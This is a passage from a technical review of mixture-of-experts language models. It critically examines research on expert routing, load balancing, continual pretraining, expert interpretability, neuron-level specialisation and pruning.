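In the paper's layer-by-layer results, committees receive the majority of the routing weight in only 15 of 90 layers (10 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, five in Qwen3 and none in OLMoE), contrary to the claim in its summary that they consistently do so. The large shares also mostly follow from the overlap result, because when a layer chooses the same eight experts for every domain, three of them will hold about three-eighths of the weight.

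The method also limits the size of a committee. In a model with $k = 8$, the nine domains have 72 top-$k$ places between them, and each member needs at least eight of these, so a committee can have at most nine members. This limit depends on $k$ and not on the total number of experts, yet Wang, Xu and colleagues treat the similar committee sizes in models with 64 and 128 experts as evidence that committees arise from sparse routing itself.

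### How far does the committee extend?

Reading the router only at the last token is a more serious limitation. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with a fixed phrase such as "Answer:", after which the model has to choose a letter, whatever the subject. Similar routing across subjects at that token would be weak evidence of how the network processed the legal or chemical terms in the question.

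The paper's analysis of individual words is consistent with this. Committee experts in OLMoE and Qwen3 repeatedly handled words such as "which", "what", "suppose" and "the" in several domains, while specialist terms went to many different experts. The paper interprets the committee experts as a core that handles reasoning and grammar, surrounded by experts that hold specialised knowledge. The words suggest a role in grammar and question format, but they can't show that an expert carries out reasoning.

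*Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026) counted every token and found much more variation. It identified the experts in OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE that had at least about 80% of the usage of the busiest expert in their layer. These experts differed considerably between books and computer code. Scientific papers and code shared several, perhaps because both contain a lot of formal notation. OLMoE's routing is therefore similar across subjects at the end of a test question but differs across kinds of text.

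Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, grouped into four regions. Committees of one to four experts appeared again and received 12 to 66% of the routing weight, but most of their members were different. In the 14 layers that the paper lists for the web text, only eight of the 28 committee members had also been on the MMLU committee for the same layer.

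Membership also depended on $k$, the number of experts the model ran. When OLMoE ran six experts instead of eight, 39% of the original members remained, and when it ran four, 17% remained. Part of this drop comes from the definition of membership, which uses $k$ as its cut-off.

Committee experts seem to matter for the test. Suppressing the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced correct answers from 39% to 12% in layer 2, 9% in layer 10 and 3% in layer 26. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36 and 38%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare this with suppressing other, equally used experts. The lowest score is also below chance, since guessing among four options on the 62% of questions the model still answered would give about 16% correct. Suppressing the committee may therefore have disrupted how the model gives an answer as well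 as what it knows.

### Does the committee count against load balancing?

Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that networks naturally concentrate their work in a small core of experts, so training methods that push for equal usage may slow learning and waste computation on experts outside the core. They didn't test this, because they examined only finished models. A test would require training models with and without these methods.

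The committees are also compatible with even usage overall. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, and the same eight of 64 experts always process the last one, while the other 99 are spread evenly across all 64. Those eight experts would each receive only 7% more than an equal share, so load balancing over a large batch would barely affect them. A model balanced in training can still have uneven usage on a particular text. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) found this for a DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

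The claim about wasted experts is also doubtful. He, Ding and colleagues found in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) that removing the least used quarter of experts lowered performance by more than 10%.

In a more direct test, Hou and Yurtsever (2026, *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*) trained small models with 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer and switched the training data to computer code halfway through. In the 64-expert version that started on books, final perplexity on held-out text was 3.30 without balancing and between 3.29 and 3.31 with three balancing methods. Without balancing, 45% of the experts ended with less than a quarter of an equal share. Balancing therefore changed usage greatly without making predictions noticeably better or worse, and these runs give no sign that it held back learning. However, the unbalanced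 version was run only once, and larger models might behave differently.

### Fine-tuning with a frozen router

Training can change an expert's usage without changing the router at all. Suppose that a router with two experts has the rows $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 1)$. A token with the vector $(1.0, 0.9)$ goes to expert 1. If training alters an earlier part of the network so that the same token arrives as $(0.9, 1.0)$, it goes to expert 2. In general, when a token's vector changes by $\Delta x$, expert $j$ overtakes expert $i$ if

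$$(r_j - r_i) \cdot \Delta x > s_i - s_j$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the original scores. A small lead is therefore easy to reverse. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) makes this point about routers whose probabilities are nearly equal across experts.

Choices can still be stable when the probabilities are nearly equal. In a model with routers of this kind, described in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), adding the noise used in training left the choice of units unchanged for 85 to 98% of tokens, depending on the layer. The noise was usually too small to reverse even the slight differences in probability between chosen and unchosen units.

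Wang, Li and Li measured the effect of such changes in fine-tuned models. They trained Mixtral on about 20,000 programming examples and OLMoE on about 37,000 clinical guidelines, for one pass through the data. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to selected matrices, on the attention layers, the experts, or both. They kept the router frozen each time and compared each expert's usage before and after fine-tuning.

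Tuning the attention layers changed usage the most, and tuning only the experts changed it the least. Whenever tuning included attention, the changes were largest near the two ends of the network. They were concentrated in the first four and last eight of Mixtral's 32 layers, and in the first three and last five of OLMoE's 16. The changes from tuning only the experts were spread more evenly, with slightly more in later layers.

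The order of operations within a block explains part of the difference. The router reads the token's vector after attention has modified it, so tuning attention affects routing in the same block and in every later one. The experts run after the router, so tuning them can affect routing only in later blocks. When only the experts are tuned, routing in the first block can't change, because nothing before its router has changed.

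This doesn't explain why attention tuning had less effect in the middle of the network. The layers where usage changed most are similar to those where routing differs most between languages, which might mean that routing near the first and last layers depends more on the form of the text. The fine-tuning experiments don't test this. They also used a different dataset for each model, so differences between Mixtral and OLMoE could come from the model or the data.

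These changes are unlikely to be due to chance. In separate tests, Wang, Li and Li found that usage patterns measured on random samples of more than 1,000 examples had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the pattern from a much larger sample.

### Does balance recover after a change of data?

Developers often continue pretraining a finished model on new data, and they usually train the router too. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects balance and earlier knowledge in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*. They trained four mixtures of experts, each with about 2 billion total parameters, on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then continued for 200 billion tokens on German text or code. In the main runs, they mixed in original English text, a practice called replay. The replayed text made up 40% of the data in the German stage and 30% in the code stage.

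Two of the models balanced usage with a penalty and two with Sinkhorn routing. When the researchers switched the training data to German without replay, the most-used experts in the penalty-balanced models were used much more. Within 500 steps (about 1 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the second stage), usage in these models was well balanced again, and more even than in the Sinkhorn models. Usage in the Sinkhorn models changed only slightly after the switch, probably because Sinkhorn routing explicitly balances assignments in every batch.

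The best design had 31 routed experts per layer, so an equal share of assignments would be 3.2%. At the end of training with replay, the busiest expert in the median layer received 4.05% of assignments on English text and 4.15% on German. The paper defines its measure as a fraction of tokens, but an equal share would then be 9.7%, so these figures must be fractions of assignments. A model trained on both languages from the start used its experts less evenly, with 4.84% on English and 5.81% on German.

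Expert usage became even again whether or not the model still performed well on English text. With replay, the loss on English text rose by 0.037 during the German stage. Without replay it rose by 1.055, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 65%. A quick return to even usage therefore doesn't mean that the experts still work well on the old data.

The researchers also measured how often the model chose the same experts for the same English text before and after the second stage. Agreement was lowest in the earliest layers, highest in layers 2 to 13 and slightly lower after that. Without replay, agreement was 10 to 15% lower throughout the network. The model that forgot most had also changed its routing most, especially in the early layers. Thérien and colleagues suggest that forgetting and routing changes may be linked, but replay affects all of a model's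 parameters, so this comparison can't show that changed routing caused the forgetting.

### What happens without a strong balancing method?

Hou and Yurtsever compared balancing methods during a similar change. They trained OLMoE for 16,500 steps on the data from its last pretraining stage and then for another 16,500 on code. One method was the fixed-step bias described earlier. They also proposed changing each bias in proportion to the size of the imbalance:

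$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + K(1 - E f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is again the expert's usage share, and $K$ is a fixed constant. An expert that receives no tokens gains $K$ at every step, while one with a nearly equal share hardly changes.

| Balancing method | MaxVio before code | MaxVio after code | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier data | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 5.76 | 2.24 | 6.07 | 51% |
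| Auxiliary loss | 1.09 | 4.51 | 2.24 | 6.07 | 51% |
| Fixed-step bias | 0.72 | 1.03 | 2.24 | 6.28 | 48% |
| Proportional bias | 0.66 | 0.87 | 2.23 | 6.28 | 48% |

OLMoE runs eight of 64 experts for each token, so with equal use each expert would run on 12.5% of tokens. A MaxVio of 5.76 means that the busiest expert in a layer ran on about 85% of tokens, on average. The original model had learned to use its experts fairly evenly on the earlier data, but that balance did not carry over to code. The recovery that Thérien and colleagues saw therefore probably depended on active balancing. It's less clear why the auxiliary loss restored balance in their models but did little here. The two studies used different models and data, and Hou and Yurtsever could reduce the imbalance by strengthening the penalty, but this worsened perplexity and accuracy.

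The results on earlier data give some support to the objection to load balancing. All four versions learned code equally well, but the two with the most even usage forgot more of the earlier data. Hou and Yurtsever suggest that balancing sent code to experts that specialised in other subjects, and that training then overwrote what those experts had learned. They did not track individual experts to test this. The evidence also concerns forgetting after training on a narrow dataset without replay, whereas the objection is about how efficiently a model learns.

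### Adding languages to an English model

Continued training on more languages doesn't necessarily give each language its own experts. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained OLMoE on 35 billion tokens, with documents drawn equally from English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. They expected this to make routing more specific to each language.

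Before this training, the model's later layers sent the non-English languages to much the same small set of experts, and English to others. Training spread the non-English languages over more experts. Differences between languages grew mainly in the last layers, so the prediction was right only there. They stayed about the same in the middle layers and shrank slightly in the first.

In the last layer, languages that shared more tokens were routed more similarly (rank correlation between overlap and divergence −0.56). Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and had similar routing. English and Dutch had different routing despite being in the same language family, and they share only about 9%. Token overlap predicted routing better than measures of family, grammar, sound and geography did. Part of what looks like specialisation by language may therefore be a response to particular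 tokens.

### Finding the cause of a shift

An expert's share of usage can change because the data, the token vectors or the router changed. For example, if an expert's share was 10% when the original network processed the old data and is 25% when a retrained network processes new data, any of these changes could have contributed. An analyst can separate the causes by changing one at a time.

| Network | Data | Expert's share |
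|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | 10% |
| Original | New | 16% |
| Retrained, with this layer's original router put back | New | 22% |
| Retrained | New | 25% |

The first two rows differ only in the data, which accounts for 6 points. The second and third rows use the same text and the same router, so the next 6 points come from changes in the vectors that reach this layer. The last 3 points come from the router, including any balancing biases. Putting back one layer's router doesn't change the vectors that layer receives, so the comparison isolates the router's effect in that layer. The result can depend on the order of the steps, because a new router may respond differently to old vectors than to new ones.

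Most of the studies above cover only some of these comparisons. The multilingual studies of frozen networks change only the input. Wang, Li and Li froze the router, so changes in usage on the same text had to come from the vectors. Thérien and colleagues kept the text fixed but trained the whole network, so the vectors, the router or both could have caused the changes. The Kimi-VL test in *Lit Up but Not Needed* changed only the balancing biases, but in every layer, so the vectors reaching later layers changed as well.

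Usage shares alone can also miss a change. If two experts exchange half of their tokens, their shares stay the same even though many tokens now go to a different expert. The agreement measure of Thérien and colleagues detects such changes by comparing routing choices token by token. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* describes a similar count on the same text before and after adaptation, with and without frozen routers.

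An expert's function can change even when the routing stays the same. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, trained an image and text model on eight tasks in sequence, with small trainable experts added to a frozen network. On test examples from the first task, the router's choices moved further from the original ones as training went on. The researchers then froze the experts saved after each later task and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy did not return to its original level, and it fell especially sharply with the experts saved after the second and fifth tasks. This shows that the experts themselves had lost some of their ability on the first task.

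## Does an expert's usage tell us what it does?

An expert's function can change while its routing stays the same, so usage can't define what an expert does. Usage can still be evidence of function, but researchers disagree about how good that evidence is. Some describe experts as specialists whose task can be described in a short phrase. Others argue that an expert serves many unrelated features, that its usage simply follows the geometry of the token vectors, or that specialisation lies in the neurons inside experts.

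### Putting labels on experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, labelled hundreds of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They concluded that most experts handle a narrow linguistic or semantic task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than specialising in a broad domain, such as biology, or detecting particular tokens.

Since usage doesn't measure contribution, the researchers searched for the tokens on which the length of each expert's weighted output, $g_i \lVert F_i(x) \rVert$, was greatest.

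1. Run 2 million tokens through the model in passages of 32 tokens, and keep the 40 passages that contain the expert's longest outputs.
2. Show 20 of these passages to a language model and ask for a label of 3 to 12 words. The language model also sees which three next tokens the expert's output favours most. The researchers find these by multiplying the output by the matrix that turns the network's final vectors into next-token scores.
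3. Show a second language model the label, 10 of the other passages and 10 passages from other experts in the same layer, and ask which ones fit.

The result is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of accepted passages that really belong to the expert) with recall $R$ (the share of the expert's passages that the language model accepts):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Most experts scored above 0.8. When a label failed, it was often too narrow. For example, the label for expert 10 in OLMoE's layer 15 was about verbs of achievement and overcoming, and it had an F1 score of 0.18. Every passage accepted under this label was correct, but the label covered only one in ten of the expert's passages because the expert also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

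A high score shows that the label fits the expert's strongest outputs, which are a tiny fraction of all its outputs. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per token, so under equal use each expert would process about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but the label and its test come from 40 passages.

### Comparing an expert's inputs with its outputs

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without written labels. They divided OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. Let $P_i(c)$ be the fraction of expert $i$'s tokens that belong to cluster $c$, and $Q(c)$ the average of this fraction over all experts in the layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

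$$S_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M(c) = \frac{P_i(c)+Q(c)}{2}$$

The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. For example, if there are two clusters and an expert takes 90% of its tokens from one of them, while the layer average for that cluster is 50%, the expert scores 0.15. The researchers subtracted the score that a random sample of the same size would produce. They computed one score from the tokens the router sends to the expert and another from the tokens the expert's output favours.

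| Expert in OLMoE | Task according to the label | Input score, 10 clusters | Input score, 5,000 clusters | Output score, 10 clusters | Output score, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Terms from role-playing games | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Asian and African names | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

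A list of the tokens sent to the LaTeX expert would look much like a list for the whole layer, and only the expert's output shows that its task is narrow. The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and" and "into" from passages about games, where it raises the probability of terms such as "raid" and "spell". The input score doesn't account for context, so it doesn't reflect this pattern. By contrast, the router sends the expert for names a narrow range of tokens, but that expert's outputs are varied fragments of words.

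In OLMoE's late layers, output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that these experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains. But merging clusters can only reduce the divergence between two distributions, so almost any expert would score higher with finer clusters. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence, but they don't rule out specialisation by subject either, because not all 10 clusters are subjects. One consists of word stems such as "analys", "correl" and "walked".

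The researchers also tested whether the labels predict the experts' behaviour on new text. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they generated 20 sentences from the label alone. Each sentence had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target's score. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

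Both figures need a baseline. Only eight experts run, so any selected expert that raises the target's score must be among the top eight. An average expert would be absent from 87.5% of tokens, so an absence of 80% is not unusual. The contrast is the useful evidence, because the router consistently selected the expert for its own sentences. This confirms that the labels are at least partly accurate about when an expert runs. It doesn't show that the model needs the expert for the task, because the researchers measured the expert's contribution without removing it.

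Herbst and colleagues also argue that sparse routing makes experts easier to interpret than dense layers. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as nouns or loops in code, from the activity of a few neurons. With a single neuron, classifiers did better on mixtures of experts than on dense models. However, the researchers kept the best result from all experts and layers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts while a dense Qwen3 model has only 36 layers. The best of 6,144 results would tend to be higher than the best of 36 even if the neurons were no clearer. The classifiers for each expert also received only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already partly sorted them.

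Interpretation would be simpler still if one expert determined most of a layer's output. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested this in DeepSeekMoE, which has two shared experts and runs six of 64 routed ones. Using only the routed expert with the highest weight raised perplexity by about 5%. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 with the normal ones, but both include the token's vector from before the experts. If that vector were ten times as long as each of two unrelated expert outputs, adding one or the other would give vectors with a similarity of 0.99. The small change in perplexity is better evidence and fits the redundancy that Engmann and colleagues found in OLMoE, but it doesn't identify what the top expert does.

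### One expert, many unrelated features

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) starts from the fact that text contains far more kinds of content than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several kinds. These might be related, such as anatomy and diseases, or unrelated.

To find out, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a token's vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that contributed most to predicting when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning.

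If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. Twenty random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters if the clusters were equal in size. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B, so they combine many topics, though not at random. One expert, for example, responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. Clusters of unequal size would lower the random figure, so real experts may be closer to random than they appear in this comparison.

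Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such combinations. First, unrelated features rarely occur on the same token, so an expert can store a separate computation for each with little interference. Second, load balancing over small batches spreads each topic over many experts.

They tested descriptions of experts more strictly than Herbst and colleagues had. For each expert, a language model judged 15 passages in which the expert ran and 85 in which it didn't. The table gives average F1 scores.

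| Basis of the description | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Features that predict routing (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Strongest outputs (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The original test had equal numbers of matching and non-matching passages, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67. It also used only passages with strong outputs, and the language model judged them more leniently. Still, labels based on strong outputs did badly as descriptions of when an expert runs, and they scored zero for 19% of the OLMoE experts. Descriptions based on features did better, perhaps partly because they draw on 45 features per expert and can be much longer, but they still leave much of the routing unexplained.

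### Usage follows the geometry of token vectors

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain usage without assigning tasks to experts. Because a router is a single matrix, similar vectors get similar scores. Let $R$ be that matrix, with rows $r_i$, and let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the vectors of two tokens. The researchers prove that

$$\lVert Rx_a - Rx_b \rVert \le \lVert R\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x_a - x_b) \rVert + \lVert R(I-\Pi)(x_a - x_b) \rVert$$

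The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which the vectors of real text vary most, and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The norm $\lVert R\Pi \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along the directions $\Pi$ keeps. The last term covers all other directions and is small if text varies little in them. Two tokens with nearly the same vector therefore get nearly the same scores. If the distance between their scores is less than half the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th highest scores of one token, the router chooses the same experts for both.

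When that gap is small, even slight differences matter. In one test, removing the 848 of 2,048 directions in which the vectors varied least usually left the highest-scoring expert the same, but it changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40% of tokens.

Similar usage does not imply similar vectors, because very different vectors can get the same scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has token vectors of length 2,048 and 128 experts per layer, so a vector can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting any score. A router can also combine unrelated features. If $r_1 = (1, 1)$, tokens with the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both get a score of 1 from expert 1, although the vectors are at right angles. The bound supports only the claim that similar vectors are sufficient for similar usage, although the paper's summary also calls them necessary.

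Measurements on five models matched this account. Tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, while tokens with different vectors had either similar or different scores. The same was true of whole passages. The vectors of mathematical texts were more similar to one another than to those of general web pages, which explains why mathematical texts tended to use different experts.

A word's meaning affects routing in the same way. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick placed "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about coding. GPT-OSS-20B's first layer sent the word to many of the same experts in both, but the overlap shrank in later layers, where attention has added more context to the word's vector. This is only one example, but it shows that usage can depend on more than the token.

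### Why balancing hides what tokens have in common

The same paper proves that load balancing makes a router ignore directions shared by all tokens. Suppose each token's vector is $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the individual parts $\xi_t$ average to zero. If the scores are small, the average probability of expert $i$ is approximately

$$\bar{p}_i \approx \frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{E}\left(r_i \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{E}\sum_j r_j \cdot \mu\right)$$

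The individual parts cancel out. Balancing pushes every average probability towards $1/E$, so the term in brackets must approach zero, which requires $r_i \cdot \mu$ to be the same for every expert. The shared part then raises all scores equally and has no effect on which experts run. With two experts, for example, if the shared part adds 0.2 to one score and nothing to the other, the average probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45, and balancing removes this difference.

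This could explain why Falke and colleagues found that balancing within a single sequence prevents specialisation by language. All the tokens in a sequence share a language, so the language is part of $\mu$, and the router learns to ignore it. In a batch with many languages, the language belongs to each token's individual part. However, the proof covers only the balancing objective, and a real router is also trained to reduce prediction error.

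Among trained models, GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with an auxiliary loss, showed signs of suppression. Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which balance usage without one, did not. Those two models also used a different optimiser, so the difference can't be attributed to the balancing method alone.

### The limits of reading meaning from usage

If usage reflected the subject of a text, solutions to the same problem should use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 math competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest group of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two groups as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either.

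Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by only about 60% in their routing. This was no higher than the overlap between one writer's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between one writer's repeated solutions to the same problem. The writer therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did. Each comparison was within one network, so it reflects differences between the texts rather than between the networks' experts.

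The 60% figure means little without these comparisons, because two groups that each contained three-quarters of a layer's experts would overlap by 60% even if their members were chosen independently. The result also doesn't show that the experts lack functions, since they may respond to phrasing, notation or layout, which differ between writers.

In the model Ling-mini, expert usage on the prompt was a poor guide to expert usage during the answer. The researchers gave the model pairs of similar requests, such as explaining the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in a pair, but as it wrote its answers, usage stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

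GPT-OSS-20B is a more extreme example. In its later layers, the model used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read an article about the history of Wimbledon. Expert usage diverged once the model began to answer the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the final layers were already preparing the model's standard opening for an answer. They saw no comparable effect in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't write out its reasoning. A similar effect might have contributed to the Standing Committee, which Wang, Xu and colleagues identified at the last token of each question.

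The router also gave its top expert a lower probability, on average, when the researchers shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 web texts. Training seems to fit the router to the vectors of ordinary text, and scrambled text produces vectors that fit less well. A drop in this probability could therefore help detect unusual inputs, though it wouldn't reveal what any expert does.

### Specialisation among neurons

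*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* looks for specialisation inside experts. An expert's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. On token $t$, neuron $j$ of expert $i$ has the activity $a_{ij}(t)$ and adds the vector $a_{ij}(t)\,w_{ij}$, which the layer then multiplies by the routing weight $g_i(t)$. The neuron's importance for a domain is

$$I_{ij} = \lVert w_{ij} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g_i(t)\,a_{ij}(t)\big)^2}$$

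where the sum covers all tokens from that domain, and $g_i(t)$ is zero if the expert doesn't run. For example, if $w_{ij}$ has length 2 and the product $g_i a_{ij}$ is 0.3 on one token, 0.4 on another and zero elsewhere, the importance is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Like the length of an expert's output, this measures contribution and not necessity.

The researchers applied the score to six models and nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, mostly with separate groups for free text and multiple-choice questions. In each layer they selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores, which in Qwen3-30B-A3B is 6,144 of 98,304.

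Two separate samples from the same group shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15 to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. "Domain" here includes the format of the text. Averaged over several selection sizes, free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject or in the same language shared 35% of their selected neurons, compared with 61 to 67% for two samples in the same format.

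Routing affects the importance score, so the researchers checked whether it could explain these results.

- Two samples might agree only because they use the same experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, drawing the same number of neurons at random from each expert would give an overlap of 38%. The observed overlap was 66%.
- Domains might differ only in which experts they use. If the neurons in each expert kept the same order of importance in every domain, the overlap between domains in the same model would be 29%. It was 16%, so domains rely on different neurons even within shared experts.
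- The differences might come from vocabulary. Only 6 to 11 types of token occurred in every sample. When the researchers used these tokens alone, 74 to 91% of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained.
- A neuron might score highly because its expert runs often. After correcting for this, same-domain overlap was still 27 to 40 percentage points higher than cross-domain overlap.

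The researchers also tested whether the top 10% of neurons for a domain were necessary by setting them to zero. Without the top neurons for code, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming benchmarks. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by no more than 16 points on any of nine tasks, so the effect depended on which neurons were removed, not just how many. But the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain, so the result doesn't show that other abilities survived. Some of the removed neurons were important in several domains.

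### How neurons for one domain cluster in experts

To relate neurons to experts, the researchers looked at exclusive neurons, those selected for only one of the nine groups. They called an expert enriched for a domain if the domain's share of the expert's exclusive neurons was higher than its share of the layer's by more than chance would explain. For example, if code has 10% of a layer's exclusive neurons but 20 of the 50 in one expert, its share in that expert is four times its share in the layer.

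The table shows how many experts were enriched for an average domain, what share of the domain's exclusive neurons those experts held, and how much routing they received on separate text from that domain and from the other domains.

| Model | Experts enriched | Exclusive neurons held | Routing share, own domain | Routing share, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 40% | 14% |
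| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 31% | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 32% | 11% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 36% | 16% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 27% | 23% |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 30% | 17% |

A small group of experts therefore holds most of a domain's exclusive neurons, and the router uses these experts more for that domain than for others. The size of the difference varies widely between models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts received almost three times as much of their own domain's routing as of other domains'. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the difference was only four percentage points.

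Across individual experts, the median rank correlation between enrichment and routing preference ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. Part of this correlation arises because a neuron gains importance each time its expert runs. Correcting for how often experts run lowered the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.38. Usage is therefore a real but weak guide to the neurons an expert contains.

Domains also share experts. Each of the nine groups has 13 to 23% of experts enriched for it, so the average expert is enriched for 1.2 to 2.1 groups. A single domain label would leave out part of what many experts contain.

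### Neurons change while expert rankings look stable

The researchers then followed neuron importance through training, using saved versions of OLMoE and another open model, OpenMoE. They ranked the neurons in each layer by importance, and the experts by the sum of their neurons' importance. Between consecutive saved versions of OLMoE in pretraining, the median rank correlation was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts. In OpenMoE it was 0.84 for neurons and 0.92 for experts.

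Some of this difference is expected, because an OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons and random changes in them partly cancel in the sum. Expert rankings are stable only over short periods. Between OLMoE's first pretraining version (20 billion tokens) and its last (about 5 trillion), the average correlation was 0.43 for experts and 0.34 for neurons.

To check whether neurons change when usage barely does, the researchers looked for cases in which at most 5% of the routing moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. Each case compared two neighbouring versions of the model on one domain in one layer. In OLMoE, 240 of 5,808 cases met both conditions, and 209 of those met them again on new text. In all 240, most of the change was importance moving between neurons within the same expert. However, the routing measure compares totals, so it would miss equal swaps of tokens between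 experts.

The amount of specialisation changed much less. After OLMoE's first 20 billion training tokens, samples from the same domain shared 71% of their selected neurons, and samples from different domains shared 21%. At the end of all training, the figures were 74% and 24%. A domain had its own neurons from early on, but which neurons these were kept changing. Later training on instructions and preferences mostly preserved the rankings, and the largest shift came in the first stage of that training.

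### Do the positions conflict?

The geometry result is compatible with experts having functions, because it explains how the router groups tokens but not what an expert then computes. If the vectors of tokens inside LaTeX brackets resemble one another, the router would send them to the same expert on the basis of geometry alone, and that expert could learn to close brackets. The experiments with mathematical solutions are evidence against inferring the subject or the problem from usage, but not against experts having narrow functions like this one.

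An expert could also serve unrelated features, since very different vectors can get the same router scores. If different neurons in one expert serve different domains, the expert can be used more for one domain without being devoted to it.

Researchers still disagree about whether one short label can describe an expert. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that experts may not be devoted to a single concept, but consider a short label good enough. A short label is often good enough for an expert's strongest outputs, but it is implausible as an account of everything the expert does in a model that balances usage. An average OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight, and terms from role-playing games are much rarer than that. Unless the expert labelled as handling those terms is used very rarely, it must mostly do something else. The evidence on features and neurons suggests that this other work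 is varied.

Removing a labelled expert would show how much its label leaves out. If the label is complete, performance should drop only on the labelled task. If the expert handles several unrelated features, performance should also drop where neither the label nor the expert's most frequent tokens would predict it.

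## Can rarely used experts be removed without loss?

Removing an expert is the most direct test of whether a network needs it. Some models perform almost as well on some tasks with half their experts removed, but low usage is a poor guide to which half to remove. In one experiment, removing the experts a model had used least on code eliminated nearly all its ability to write code.

The practical reason for removing experts is to save memory. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts hold 116 of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Removing half of the experts would shrink the model from about 240 gigabytes to 125.

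### What happens to a token whose expert is gone?

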